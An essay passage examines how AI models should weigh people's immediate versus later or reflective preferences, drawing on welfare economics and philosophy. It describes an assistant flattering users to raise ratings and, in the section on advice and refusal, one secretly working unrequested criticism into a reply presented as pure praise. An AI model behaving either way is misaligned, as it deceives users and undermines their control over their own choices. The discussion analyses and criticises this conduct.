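Denton, Davani and colleagues, mostly Google researchers, use "alignment myopia" to name the wider problem of focusing on immediate preferences and neglecting longer-term consequences (*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, 2026). They argue that AI use can gradually change people's skills, relationships, emotions and sense of control over their lives, and that a rating of a single reply doesn't capture these changes. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists, which found that early productivity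 gains came with a gradual loss of expertise.

Denton and colleagues review existing research and report no new experiment, and some of their evidence doesn't concern approval. For example, an assistant that was always accurate and never flattered anyone could still leave a specialist out of practice. They accept that training on immediate preferences isn't the only cause of the harms they list, and they also report benefits, such as less loneliness among people who already have some friends. Their argument is most convincing for flattery, because flattery both raises ratings and does the damage.

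They also describe a mistake that AI developers could easily repeat. Social media companies once optimised for clicks and views, then realised that these were a poor guide to what people valued and switched to optimising for long-term value, which they mostly measured by whether users kept coming back. That is a bad measure for the phone users who paid to keep their time limits, and would be for AI advice too. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the flattering model, so a developer who trained on return visits would reward flattery again. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but whether this helps depends on how the company measures that satisfaction.

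### Asking again after two days

*Position*, the paper that argues for optimising language models for well-being, proposes a more direct approach, which is to ask volunteers about regret or progress towards their goals days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on the answers only if they proved valid.

It is hard to know which reply a late answer refers to. Suppose a man asks his assistant every few days why a woman he likes hasn't texted back, and each time it tells him she is probably busy. Each reply is reasonable, but after two months he wishes he had faced the truth sooner. *Position* suggests three ways to turn his regret into training data, from the most expensive to the cheapest:

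- Developers could compare whole conversations and favour the ones that led to less regret.
- They could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out, and use its predictions as rewards.
- They could score single replies on features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as offering comfort without endorsing the user's interpretation.

Training on predicted outcomes brings back part of the original problem, because an assistant could learn to inflate the predictions, just as the shopping chatbots inflated customers' expectations. Asking people directly avoids this, but it means contacting them about personal matters long after the conversation, and those who reply may differ from those who don't.

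Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation about, say, travel or shopping after it ends. When a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation, the extension shows them the conversation again and asks for a new rating. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They rated their trust in the reply lower the second time in 32 cases and higher in eight.

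One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described to her, and one of them replied that it had been repealed. Another participant raised his rating after reading several papers on the subject. So people learn things in two days that change their view of a reply. But the overall fall in trust is weak evidence. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five qualities, and only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045). With five independent tests, at least one result this low would turn up by chance about one time in five. Also, most of the conversations were about homework, and a related email doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice.

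### Wrong forecasts and divided preferences

All the regret in the shopping experiment comes from wrong forecasts. The customer wants 8K both before and after she buys, and Liang and colleagues' proof also assumes that a person's preferences stay the same. If the chatbot had told her that the television lacked 8K, she wouldn't have bought it.

The Spanish learner, by contrast, may know on Monday evening that on Tuesday she will wish she had taken the lesson, and still watch the videos because of present bias. Warning her about the regret would tell her nothing new. A developer who trains an assistant on her Tuesday ratings is favoring what she wants on Tuesday over what she wanted on Monday, which may be right but needs a separate argument.

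The timing of the question can decide the answer. In the earlier example, the video was worth 6 to her on Monday and the lesson was worth 9 on Tuesday. If on Tuesday she cares only about what she gets that day, she will rate the lesson at 9 and the video at 0, and she would still prefer the lesson if it were worth only 1. This is an extreme case, since most people still place some value on an evening they enjoyed, but later ratings will tend to favour options whose benefits come later. Ratings on Monday night have the opposite bias.

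A low rating later on is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a wrong forecast:

| What happened | Would knowing the outcome have changed the choice? | Would a later rating reveal a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| A television turned out not to have 8K | Yes | Yes |
| A dishwasher cost $180 more than another suitable one | Yes | Only if the buyer hears about the other one |
| Flattery convinced a woman that a quarrel was all her sister's fault | Possibly | Not while she believes it |
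| The learner watched videos instead of taking her lesson | Often not | Probably, if someone asks her the next day |

Many real cases could belong in more than one row. A man who regrets sending an angry message that Claude wrote for him may have misjudged how his girlfriend would react. Or he may have known how she would react and wanted that at midnight, then changed his mind by morning. His thumbs-down looks the same either way. Claude could find out more by telling him, before he sends the message, that it will probably end the relationship. If he deletes it, he had misjudged her reaction. If he sends it and regrets it the next morning, better information wouldn't have helped him, and a developer who trains on his morning rating has decided to give his morning preference more weight than the one he had at midnight.

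## Is it paternalistic to overrule what a person picks?

A developer who trains an assistant to serve the man's morning preference overrules what he picks at midnight. That looks paternalistic, because somebody else decides what is good for him. But the morning preference is also his own. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a clearer case of paternalism, in which a parent limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The child isn't making a mistake in wanting chocolate, but the parent overrules the wish anyway.

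### Why follow people's choices?

Bernheim (2016) gives two reasons for deferring to people in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. A person's life is their own, so their views about it should come first. Nobody else can feel what they feel, so others can only make educated guesses about their feelings. The writer who asks for praise tonight knows that a publisher has just turned her down, while her assistant may know only that she usually asks for criticism.

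Better technology could weaken the second reason but not the first. Even if an assistant could predict better than the writer which reply she would be glad of, the decision would still be hers. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that we can respect people's autonomy by deferring to them, while accepting that they are sometimes wrong about what is good for them.

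People who guess what someone else really wants also have tastes and interests of their own. Bernheim wonders whether economists who side with the long-run self are just "successful workaholics believing that everyone else ought to be more like them". An AI company that charges by use also has a financial reason to conclude that the engineer who wants a quick answer would be better off with a long one. Following people's choices gives some protection against this, though a company can also influence what they choose.

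Bernheim trusts choices more than reports of happiness. In one of his examples, a woman at a party says wine would make her happier than soda, but she picks soda because she has to drive home. Her choice takes account of everything that matters to her, including the drive, which her answer about happiness leaves out. A thumbs-up for an assistant's reply could be just as narrow if it only means the reply was pleasant to read.

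### The unambiguous choice criterion

Deferring to a person's choices becomes difficult when those choices conflict. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008; journal version 2009) proposes following them only where they agree. Under its criterion, option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose a woman orders a snack a week ahead, always for four o'clock on a Monday. Sometimes she orders just after lunch, and sometimes late in the afternoon, when she is hungry. The snack and her hunger when she eats it are the same either way, so only her hunger when she orders differs. Bernheim and Rangel call this an ancillary condition, which can affect her choice but doesn't affect how good the outcome is for her.

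| Available | Her order when hungry | Her order when full |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, chocolate, stale biscuit | Chocolate | Apple |
| Apple, chocolate | Chocolate | Apple |
| Apple, stale biscuit | Apple | Apple |
| Chocolate, stale biscuit | Chocolate | Chocolate |

She never orders the biscuit when she could have something else, so it ranks last. She sometimes orders chocolate when she could have an apple and sometimes does the reverse, so neither ranks above the other.

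That doesn't make the apple and the chocolate equally good. If they were, a ten-cent discount on the apple would make it the better option. But even with the discount, she would probably order the chocolate when she is hungry, so the two would remain unranked.

The criterion can't rank options in a circle, however erratic her choices are. Suppose it ranked the apple above the chocolate, the chocolate above the biscuit, and the biscuit above the apple. On a menu of all three, the apple would rule out the chocolate, the chocolate would rule out the biscuit, and the biscuit would rule out the apple, so she could pick nothing. But she does pick something, so the criterion can't rank them this way.

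The criterion also never ranks anything above what she picked from the same menu, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion with this property can rank more pairs. If a rival criterion put the apple above the chocolate, for example, it would imply that she chose badly whenever she ordered chocolate over the apple. An assistant that uses a fuller ranking therefore has to overrule some of her choices.

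### No ranking where people most need one

However, the criterion gives no guidance where people most need it, when their choices conflict. Someone who always orders the apple doesn't need help, but the Spanish learner picks the lesson on Sunday and the video on Monday, and the criterion doesn't rank the two.

The gaps can be wide. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and cash valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. These were different students, but if one person gave both valuations, we couldn't use the criterion to determine whether she would be better off with the mug or with $5. We could still use it to rank the mug above $2, and $10 above the mug.

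Random errors can also erase a ranking. Suppose the woman hits the wrong button once in every hundred orders. After 100 chances to order an apple or a stale biscuit, there is a 63% chance that she has ordered the biscuit at least once, which leaves the two unranked. In a Bradley–Terry model every option has some chance of being picked, so with enough data nothing would rank above anything else. Bernheim and Rangel prove that small inconsistencies do little damage, but they count inconsistencies as small only if the person always picks something close to her best option, which a stale biscuit is not.

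Bernheim and Rangel have two objections to the obvious repair of following what a person usually picks and ignoring the exceptions, which amounts to serving her stable preference. First, what she usually picks depends on whether we count days or decisions. The learner prefers the lesson on every day before Monday, so counting days favours the lesson, but if she normally decides on the spot, counting actual decisions favours the video. Second, rare circumstances can be the best ones for deciding. The writer has asked for criticism on nineteen evenings out of twenty, but she may have seen most clearly what she needed on the twentieth.

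These objections have less force against a slip of the finger, which we can dismiss without counting anything.

### Discarding mistaken choices

Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding choices that people make while misunderstanding their options. Thoma gives the example of a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over a mince pie because she doesn't know it contains no meat. Her choice of a worse dessert shouldn't count as evidence against the pie.

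It is hard to tell from a person's choices alone whether they misunderstood the options, so we need other evidence. Suppose a man picks one option when he hears both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that he had to read the written part in a dark room, we have a reason to trust his first choice.

Under Bernheim's (2016) stricter test, a choice is a mistake if it is based on an understanding of the options that conflicts with the information the person had, and if they would have chosen differently with an accurate understanding. Regret alone doesn't show a mistake. For example, a woman picks a yellow box because she remembers it as holding bananas, but finds pears. If she says only that she would have been happier with the red box, which holds apples, she may have changed her mind. But if she says she forgot about the pears and would otherwise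 have picked the red box, she has identified a mistake.

Under this approach, a misinformed shopper's purchase of a television without 8K doesn't count, but the learner's choice of the video does, even if she regrets it on Tuesday.

Discarding mistaken choices could also settle the snack example, though not necessarily in favour of the apple. Read and van Leeuwen's results suggest that people who order just after lunch underestimate how much they will want something filling later. If the woman's answers about how hungry she expected to be confirmed that she made this mistake, the assistant would discard her after-lunch orders and rank chocolate above the apple. An assistant that discarded the orders she placed while hungry because chocolate is unhealthy would be imposing its own values.

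In 2008, Bernheim and Rangel argued that choices are a proper guide "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". In his 2016 paper, Bernheim kept the ranking rule but justified it by deferring to the judgments behind choices. He trusts people's judgments about what they want for its own sake and, if they are correctly informed, about how to get it.

Like Slovic, he also thinks people often construct their preferences as they decide, and may weigh things differently in another context. He rejects the idea that they have "true preferences" already in their heads. What a person orders when hungry and what they order when full may therefore both reflect sound judgments.

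### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Behavioural welfare economics tries to judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Much of the field does this by stripping the errors out of a person's choices to recover what they would have chosen with perfect reasoning. Infante and colleagues argue that economists who do this imagine a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and have no evidence that such an agent exists.

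Their main example is Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a version of Joe, called SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may have no formula for weighing one against the other. If his reasoning doesn't settle the matter and he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he makes no error in reasoning by taking it. His choices would then depend on the display just as Joe's do, and an assistant would have no hidden preference to uncover.

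The economist Robert Sugden, one of the three, would rather judge how much opportunity people have, which he considers more fundamental than their welfare. According to Thoma, Sugden's criterion counts a person as better off whenever they gain options without losing any. By this standard, adding chocolate to a menu of apples and biscuits makes the woman better off, whatever she then orders.

More options don't always help, though. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who buys strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. Most of the phone users who could set time limits chose to restrict themselves. Sugden could reply that being able to set a limit is itself an opportunity, but that reply doesn't address the jam example.

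Thoma agrees with much of the criticism. If economists mean that people have a complete set of hidden preferences in their heads, the claim is psychologically unrealistic. If they mean only what people would want under ideal conditions, those preferences may have nothing to do with what people want now. For example, someone who knew everything might not want to read, but that doesn't give the rest of us a reason to stop reading.

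But Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives, because it doesn't need a hidden ranking. People have desires about the features of their options, such as health, taste and cost, and these desires may be too vague to fix an exact trade-off. The snack orders could come about like this, with made-up scores out of ten:

| Snack | Health | Taste | Overall when hungry (30% health, 70% taste) | Overall when full (60% health, 40% taste) |
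|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 8 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Chocolate | 2 | 9 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| Stale biscuit | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The biscuit comes last whatever the weights are, so a ranking that puts it last reflects what she wants. If both sets of weights are reasonable, her desires don't determine whether the apple or the chocolate is better for her, and the criterion correctly leaves them unranked. *Do I contradict myself*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, makes a similar point about films. The author's favourite depends on their mood, and they wouldn't want their moods to stop changing, though they would like more control over the changes.

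This is a good answer to Sugden, whose own criterion also leaves many pairs of menus unranked, such as one with only an apple and one with only chocolate. It doesn't solve the problem of random slips. Thoma also accepts that the framework allows some paternalism about means, because it lets an outsider set aside a choice that would defeat the person's own aims. Someone who defers to people's choices out of respect might object even to that. *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2025) reports that there is still no consensus on how to make that inference.

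### When the assistant has to give one answer

Suppose the woman tells her assistant to order a snack for next Monday but doesn't say which one. She has chosen to delegate, so the assistant respects her choice by picking one.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion rules out the biscuit but allows either of the other two snacks, so the assistant has to choose between them in some other way, perhaps by asking her. The criterion would help more if there were thirty snacks and she had consistently rejected most of them. Thoma's reading allows the assistant to order the apple without overruling her, as long as it doesn't claim that she really prefers the apple.

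Sugden's criterion compares menus, so the assistant can't use it to decide which snack to order. By that criterion, ordering an apple that she can swap for chocolate until Monday is better than ordering one she can't swap. Even if she can swap, she may keep whatever the assistant picked first. The lawyer Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made the same point about cafeterias, where the director has to put something at the front of the counter. Some influence is unavoidable, so influence alone can't make an assistant paternalistic.

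The writer, by contrast, has said what she wants. If tonight's request really conflicts with her nineteen earlier requests for criticism, the criterion ranks neither reply above the other, and the earlier requests don't show that criticism would be better for her tonight.

The writer's earlier requests and her present choice may not conflict. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a circumstance would remain if someone else made the decision. If her assistant ordered the snack, the woman's state while ordering would no longer be part of the situation. The publisher's rejection would remain, because the writer would still have to read the reply on the same bad evening. Praise after a rejection is therefore a different option from praise on an ordinary night, and her earlier requests don't count against it.

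If the requests do conflict, the criterion doesn't favor praise either, so the case for doing what she asks depends on her right to decide. Sugden's approach adds a practical reason to give her praise tonight, since she can't unread criticism but can still ask for it tomorrow.

### Advice, refusal and silent substitution

An assistant that thinks the writer is making a mistake can add advice, refuse her request, or give her something else without telling her. Infante and colleagues quote the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who hold that rational persuasion leaves people in control of their decisions, but that deceiving them or limiting their options risks bypassing their will.

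Giving advice is the option that overrules her choice the least. The assistant could praise the chapter as she asked, then mention that she usually finds criticism useful and that it can give her some tomorrow. But if its advice included a list of the chapter's faults, it would be giving her the criticism she had just declined.

Good advice can lead to choices that deserve more deference. Bernheim imagines a man who knows little about finance and would save nothing for retirement. Advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships would get him to save 10% of his income. If an adviser explained the consequences without recommending anything, he would choose to save 8%, or 10% if the only alternative were zero. Bernheim counts only the choices the man makes with the adviser's help. Because the man would then choose 10% over zero, Bernheim concludes that the advertisements are better for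 him than no intervention. An AI assistant could act as the adviser, but that leaves open whether the man's advised choice should count if he never gets the advice.

An assistant that refuses a request takes an option away, but it does so openly, so the writer can argue, explain her reasons or ask someone else. A refusal is more serious if she has no one else to ask. It is paternalistic only if it is meant for her own good. Refusing to help her harass a reviewer isn't paternalistic, because it is meant to protect the reviewer.

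An assistant overrules a person most when it secretly replaces what she asked for. Suppose she asks for pure praise, but the assistant decides that she really wants criticism and works some into a reply that it presents as pure praise. She can't object, because she doesn't know that it has ignored her request. The assistant also learns very little from her reaction. If she thanks it for doing what she asked, her thanks are based on a misunderstanding, so by Bernheim and Rangel's rule they shouldn't count as approval of the substitute.

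A developer who trains an assistant on people's later regrets can overrule every user's choices at once. The developer could at least tell users what the assistant aims for and let them change that aim.

The best case for overruling someone without asking first is an emergency. Bernheim describes American visitors to London who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know the traffic comes from the right. He would pull such a person out of the way of a bus, and he expects they would thank him. The pedestrian has clearly misjudged the situation, and there is no time to explain. Most requests to an assistant are less urgent. If a user asks for flights to Sydney but seems to mean the one in Nova Scotia, the assistant has time to ask.

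## Does a preference count for more if the person would endorse it on reflection?

Bernheim would pull a pedestrian out of the way of a bus partly because he expects the pedestrian to thank him afterwards. Some philosophers and economists think any preference gets its weight from this kind of approval. On their view, an assistant should serve a person's considered preference. They disagree about what counts as reflection, so their tests can give different results for a writer who asks only for praise.

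### Four tests for a preference

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may depend on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Suppose a writer wants praise because a publisher turned her down this afternoon. Under Harsanyi's test, her true preference is what she would want if she were calm. But if she were calm she would not need consolation, so the test removes her best reason for wanting praise.

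In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt added a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, at the moments when they matter, and a desire is rational if it survives. The writer could do this by recalling, whenever she felt like asking for praise, the weak paragraphs she once kept because someone admired them. If the wish fades, it fails the test, but the desire behind her nineteen requests for criticism has to pass too. Perhaps a harsh teacher convinced her that only painful comments are honest, and her taste for them would fade if she remembered how many drafts they made her abandon.

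Peter Railton's 1986 version deals with the problem of the calm writer by defining a person's good as what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want, given her actual situation. Railton imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real one to want clear fluids, even if he wasn't thirsty himself. Similarly, a fully informed version of the writer might not need praise but still want her actual self to have some tonight, if it would get her back to her desk tomorrow. The person who knows everything in Thoma's example might not want to read, but could still want the rest of us to.

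Harry Frankfurt looked at people's desires about their own desires, rather than at their information. In his 1971 example, an unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act, while a willing addict is content with the desire. Frankfurt was explaining free will and personhood, not what is good for people, but an assistant could borrow the distinction. If the writer types "I know I shouldn't need this, but tell me it's good", she wants praise and wishes she didn't. If she types "I've earned a night off", she seems content with wanting one.

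An advantage of this test is that an assistant can ask the actual person. But the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire doesn't gain authority just by being about another desire. The writer may have picked up her contempt for comfort from the same harsh teacher. She could also ask whether she endorses the contempt, then whether she endorses that endorsement, and so on. Frankfurt later answered that the questions can stop when she is wholehearted, meaning she has no conflicting desire left. But she could be wholehearted about something false, which Brandt's and Railton's tests would detect.

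### Would the ideal adviser still be her?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that appealing to informed preferences is unworkable. To say which of two lives is better for the writer, her adviser has to know what it is like to live each one, and she can learn some of that only by living them. Suppose one is a quiet life of writing for friends and the other is a career of deadlines and reviews. If the adviser lives the career second, she will remember the quiet life, so she won't find out what the career is like for someone who has known nothing else.

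Sobel considers wiping the adviser's memory before each life and restoring everything at the end. The adviser would then suddenly remember having judged each life by its own standards, and nothing ensures that her reaction would be a sound comparison. She might also look down on the person she is advising. Having lived every possible life, she might see an ordinary one as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

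Connie Rosati raised a related worry about authority in 1995. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) explains that the adviser has to grasp her possible lives "both intellectually and imaginatively". Learning all this could change her temperament and what she cares about, and Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what they care about. So the writer could reasonably ask why a stranger's wishes should settle what is good for her. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that the standards for judging a life shouldn't be completely alien to the person's own goals.

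Part of Rosati's argument is that these theories identify a person with her current motives, and so leave out her ideals about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu replies, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that those ideals are among her motives. If the writer already wants to become someone who can take criticism, an adviser who recommends criticism for that reason isn't imposing an alien standard.

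Defenders can also assume an adviser who knows less. To choose between two replies, an assistant needs to know what the writer would want if she had a few more facts, such as how she worked on the mornings after earlier evenings of praise. Answering that doesn't require anyone to live several lives. Sobel's objection has more force if the writer asks whether to give up her job and write full time. Even then, the right conclusion may be that neither life is better for her, just as her desires might not settle a choice between an apple and chocolate.

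It is still unclear why better information should give a wish more authority. A passage in *Against Utilitarianism*, a discussion of Sobel's paper on the forum LessWrong, points out that these theories typically hold that the informed response makes something good for a person. We trust a working thermometer over a broken one because the room has a temperature whatever the reading, but on these theories the informed response has no separate fact to detect. A better reason to give an informed wish more authority is that people usually want their choices to rest on true beliefs. If the writer wants praise because she thinks her deadline is next month, and it is tomorrow, she would want to know. Correcting her serves an aim she already has.

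The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives informed preferences a more modest role. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) quotes his description of them as an account of what matters most to a person, which the person can "affirm or dispute". Experimenters can let people do that by showing them their own contradictions.

### When people break rules they have accepted

Nielsen and Rehbeck did this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first considered six rules of consistent choice, shown as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for lotteries. Accepting a rule meant letting it determine one of their choices, possibly for real money, instead of making that choice themselves. On average, about 85% accepted each rule. Only about 11% accepted rules that prescribed the opposite, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B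 and B over C, so people weren't just agreeing to everything.

Participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 24% rate among those who had declined it.

Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted and broken next to the choices that broke it. They could change a choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was:

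| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice when a pair comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore any part that two lotteries share, whatever it is | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
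| Don't switch when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given sum | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The remaining cases were mixed or still inconsistent. When people settled a conflict by changing only their choices or only the rule, they kept the rule and changed their choices 79% of the time. By their own later judgment, many of their original choices were mistakes. But although the rule in the sixth row was the most popular, with 90% accepting it, people were least likely to change their choices to fit it.

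### Could it be pressure from the experimenter?

Showing people on screen that they broke a rule may lead them to think they should fix something. The opposite rules give a rough measure of this effect because they are deliberately unappealing. People who had accepted and broken one of them changed their choices to fit it in 20% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 35%. The changes in choices probably reflect confusion or a wish to comply.

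People who had accepted both a rule and its opposite changed their choices in 40% of conflicts with the sensible rule and 19% of conflicts with the opposite. If confusion and compliance affect both cases equally, they could account for nearly half of this group's changes towards the sensible rules.

In an online version with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only independence, the rule about mixing, which rules out the kind of switch Ellis and Huang counted in their lottery experiment. The online participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31%. Those who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices more often than they dropped independence (36% versus 17%). Those who scored above average did both about equally often. Siding with the rule therefore isn't clearly the more reflective response.

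In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People changed their choices significantly more often for the sensible rule than for its opposite in only two of the six cases, the second and third rows of the table. Some of the other rules had too little data to detect a difference. For example, only seven conflicts involved the opposite of repeating one's own choice.

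Bayle and colleagues then tested the second-row rule online with 451 new people. Participants who had accepted and broken the rule corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect replicated, but the corresponding laboratory figures were 71% and 17%. Online participants may pay less attention, though the size of the drop suggests that how often people "endorse" a rule depends heavily on the setting.

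The evidence on the independence rule is weaker still. Slovic and Tversky (1974) and Humphrey and Kruse (2024) both found that people kept breaking it after reading an argument in its favour. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may reject the rule, or may find it too complex to see where they broke it. An assistant should respect a rejection, but someone who is confused might welcome a better explanation.

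*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) says that both ways of testing people's rules involve some sort of "education" or "preaching". Benjamin and colleagues make a similar criticism of Nielsen and Rehbeck's method. An abstract rule can seem attractive because it is simple, while the reasons for breaking it, such as the regret someone expects to feel after losing a gamble, become obvious only in a particular case.

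### Retirement plans, reconsidered twice

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments, and described the same decision in several ways without stating any rules. In one version, a risky plan had equal chances of doing well or badly by age 50. If it did well, it would pay $225,000 or $108,000 a year, again with equal chances. If it did badly, it would pay $108,000 or $52,000. Another version gave only the overall chances, which were 25% for $225,000, 50% for $108,000 and 25% for $52,000.

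When a student's answers to two versions differed, the student saw both on one screen and decided whether it made sense to choose differently. The student could then change either answer, both or neither. Of the 275 students invited to repeat the whole exercise two to four weeks later, 237 did.

These 237 students made their answers consistent in 46% of conflicts. Over the two sessions, the share of possible inconsistencies that they committed fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. But they were as likely at the end (14.2%) as at the start (13.9%) to choose differently depending on whether they had already turned down a safe investment. Some of them may have cared about the safe income they had given up, in which case this inconsistency shouldn't be treated as an error.

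Benjamin and colleagues also showed students pairs of answers that already agreed, and the students made them inconsistent only 1.9% of the time. So asking people to think again isn't enough to make them change their answers. But this test doesn't measure whether students feel pressure to remove a conflict, because the answers had none. The researchers accept that their wording may have added some pressure when answers conflicted, because it told students they had chosen one option "but" had chosen the other elsewhere. They recommend using "and" in future experiments.

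The students' explanations suggest that reflection changed some preferences as well as correcting mistakes. When students revised an inconsistency, they attributed it to an earlier mistake in 46% of their answers, while in 38% they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret both explanations as support for the revised choice. The second also fits Slovic's view that people construct preferences as they answer. If so, different questions might have led the students to want something else.

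### A conversation about respect

An assistant could guide this kind of reflection in a conversation. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system to do so with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. In their first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo judged whether a simulated character was behaving respectfully as it gathered apples near other characters' orchards. The conversation went like this:

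1. The participant judged a few varied examples and explained each judgment.
2. The system guessed what mattered to the participant, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested other things to consider.
3. The participant responded, and could go back and revise the first judgments. Seven of the 21 did.
4. The system asked about a further example whose classification it was unsure of.

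A language model then served as a personal reward model, using the whole conversation to predict how the participant would classify new examples. Blair and colleagues compared this model with a version that had the participant's judgments and explanations but no reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained only on labels. A second study asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when every option would hurt someone.

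| Method | Accuracy on respectful behaviour | Accuracy on car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

For respectful behaviour, these figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful examples, so guessing would score 50%. The language models needed only four labelled examples per person in the first study and six in the second, which helps when labels are scarce. But in the car study, ordinary labels did better once there were enough of them, and people agreed with one another more to begin with.

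The dialogue may have helped simply by giving the model more information about each person. Participants also labelled the test examples after the conversation, and some said the model's suggestions had changed their idea of respect, so the model may have been predicting preferences it had helped to create. To find out whether the dialogue revealed more lasting preferences, Blair and colleagues could have asked participants to label the examples again a month later, or given them a second dialogue with different suggestions.

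### Does reflection lead to one answer?

The returning Cornell students provide a test of this kind. Their initial choices in the two sessions agreed 68.1% of the time, and their final choices, after they had reconsidered, agreed 72.2% of the time. Among those who faced the same sums of money both times, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. By the formula for repeated choices, that is like picking a favourite 87% of the time instead of 84%. The students removed most of the contradictions within each session, but their choices became only slightly more consistent between sessions.

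Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a model in which each choice reflects a stable attitude to risk plus random error. They estimate that the variance of the error fell by about 70% over the two sessions, with no clear change in the average attitude to risk. This supports the idea that reflection reduces random error around an existing preference, although the model assumes such a preference exists. Inconsistencies were still declining after eight rounds of reconsideration, so nobody knows what people would have chosen after further reflection.

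Consistency alone doesn't determine which preference should survive. Suppose the writer prefers blunt comments to gentle ones, gentle comments to praise, and praise to blunt comments. She can break the circle by reversing any one of these preferences:

| She decides that she prefers | Her ranking becomes |
|---|---|
| Blunt comments to praise | Blunt, gentle, praise |
| Gentle comments to blunt ones | Gentle, praise, blunt |
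| Praise to gentle comments | Praise, blunt, gentle |

Any of the three replies can come first. If she tends to change her choice on whichever pair the assistant questions, its choice of question will determine what she "prefers on reflection". Benjamin and colleagues avoided this problem by asking students with circular choices to rank all the options involved at once. Students resolved 73% of the circular choices this way and declined to rank the options in the rest.

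The number of questions can also matter. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 31% of their first conflicts unresolved and 40% of their last ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, declining a rule cost $1, so people accepted more rules and faced more conflicts. The share they left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%, probably because they were tired. An assistant that asked the writer fifteen questions about her attitude to criticism might mistake fatigue for a settled view.

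A considered preference has the strongest claim when different ways of reflecting lead to it. A man who scrolls until one in the morning might wish he had slept, whether he thinks about his health, his work or how little he remembers of the videos. If he reaches the same conclusion on several mornings and again on a relaxed weekend, his preference for sleep doesn't depend on one leading question.

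If the writer would want praise after reflecting in one way and criticism after reflecting in another, she has no single considered preference for the assistant to discover. The assistant could still rule out replies she would reject however she reflected, such as praise for a chapter it hadn't read. But to choose between honest praise and criticism by predicting what she would want "on reflection", it would have to choose a way of reflecting for her, so the prediction gives it no reason to overrule what she asked for tonight.

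A little reflection can move a person away from the answer she would reach on full reflection. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that moving partway towards ideal conditions may not bring people's choices closer to the ones they would make under those conditions. Suppose the assistant reminds the writer that readers disliked the last chapter it praised. She might then ask for criticism instead of praise. But if she also knew that readers disliked only an ending she has since cut, she might go back to wanting praise.

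## What if the assistant changes the preferences it is meant to serve?

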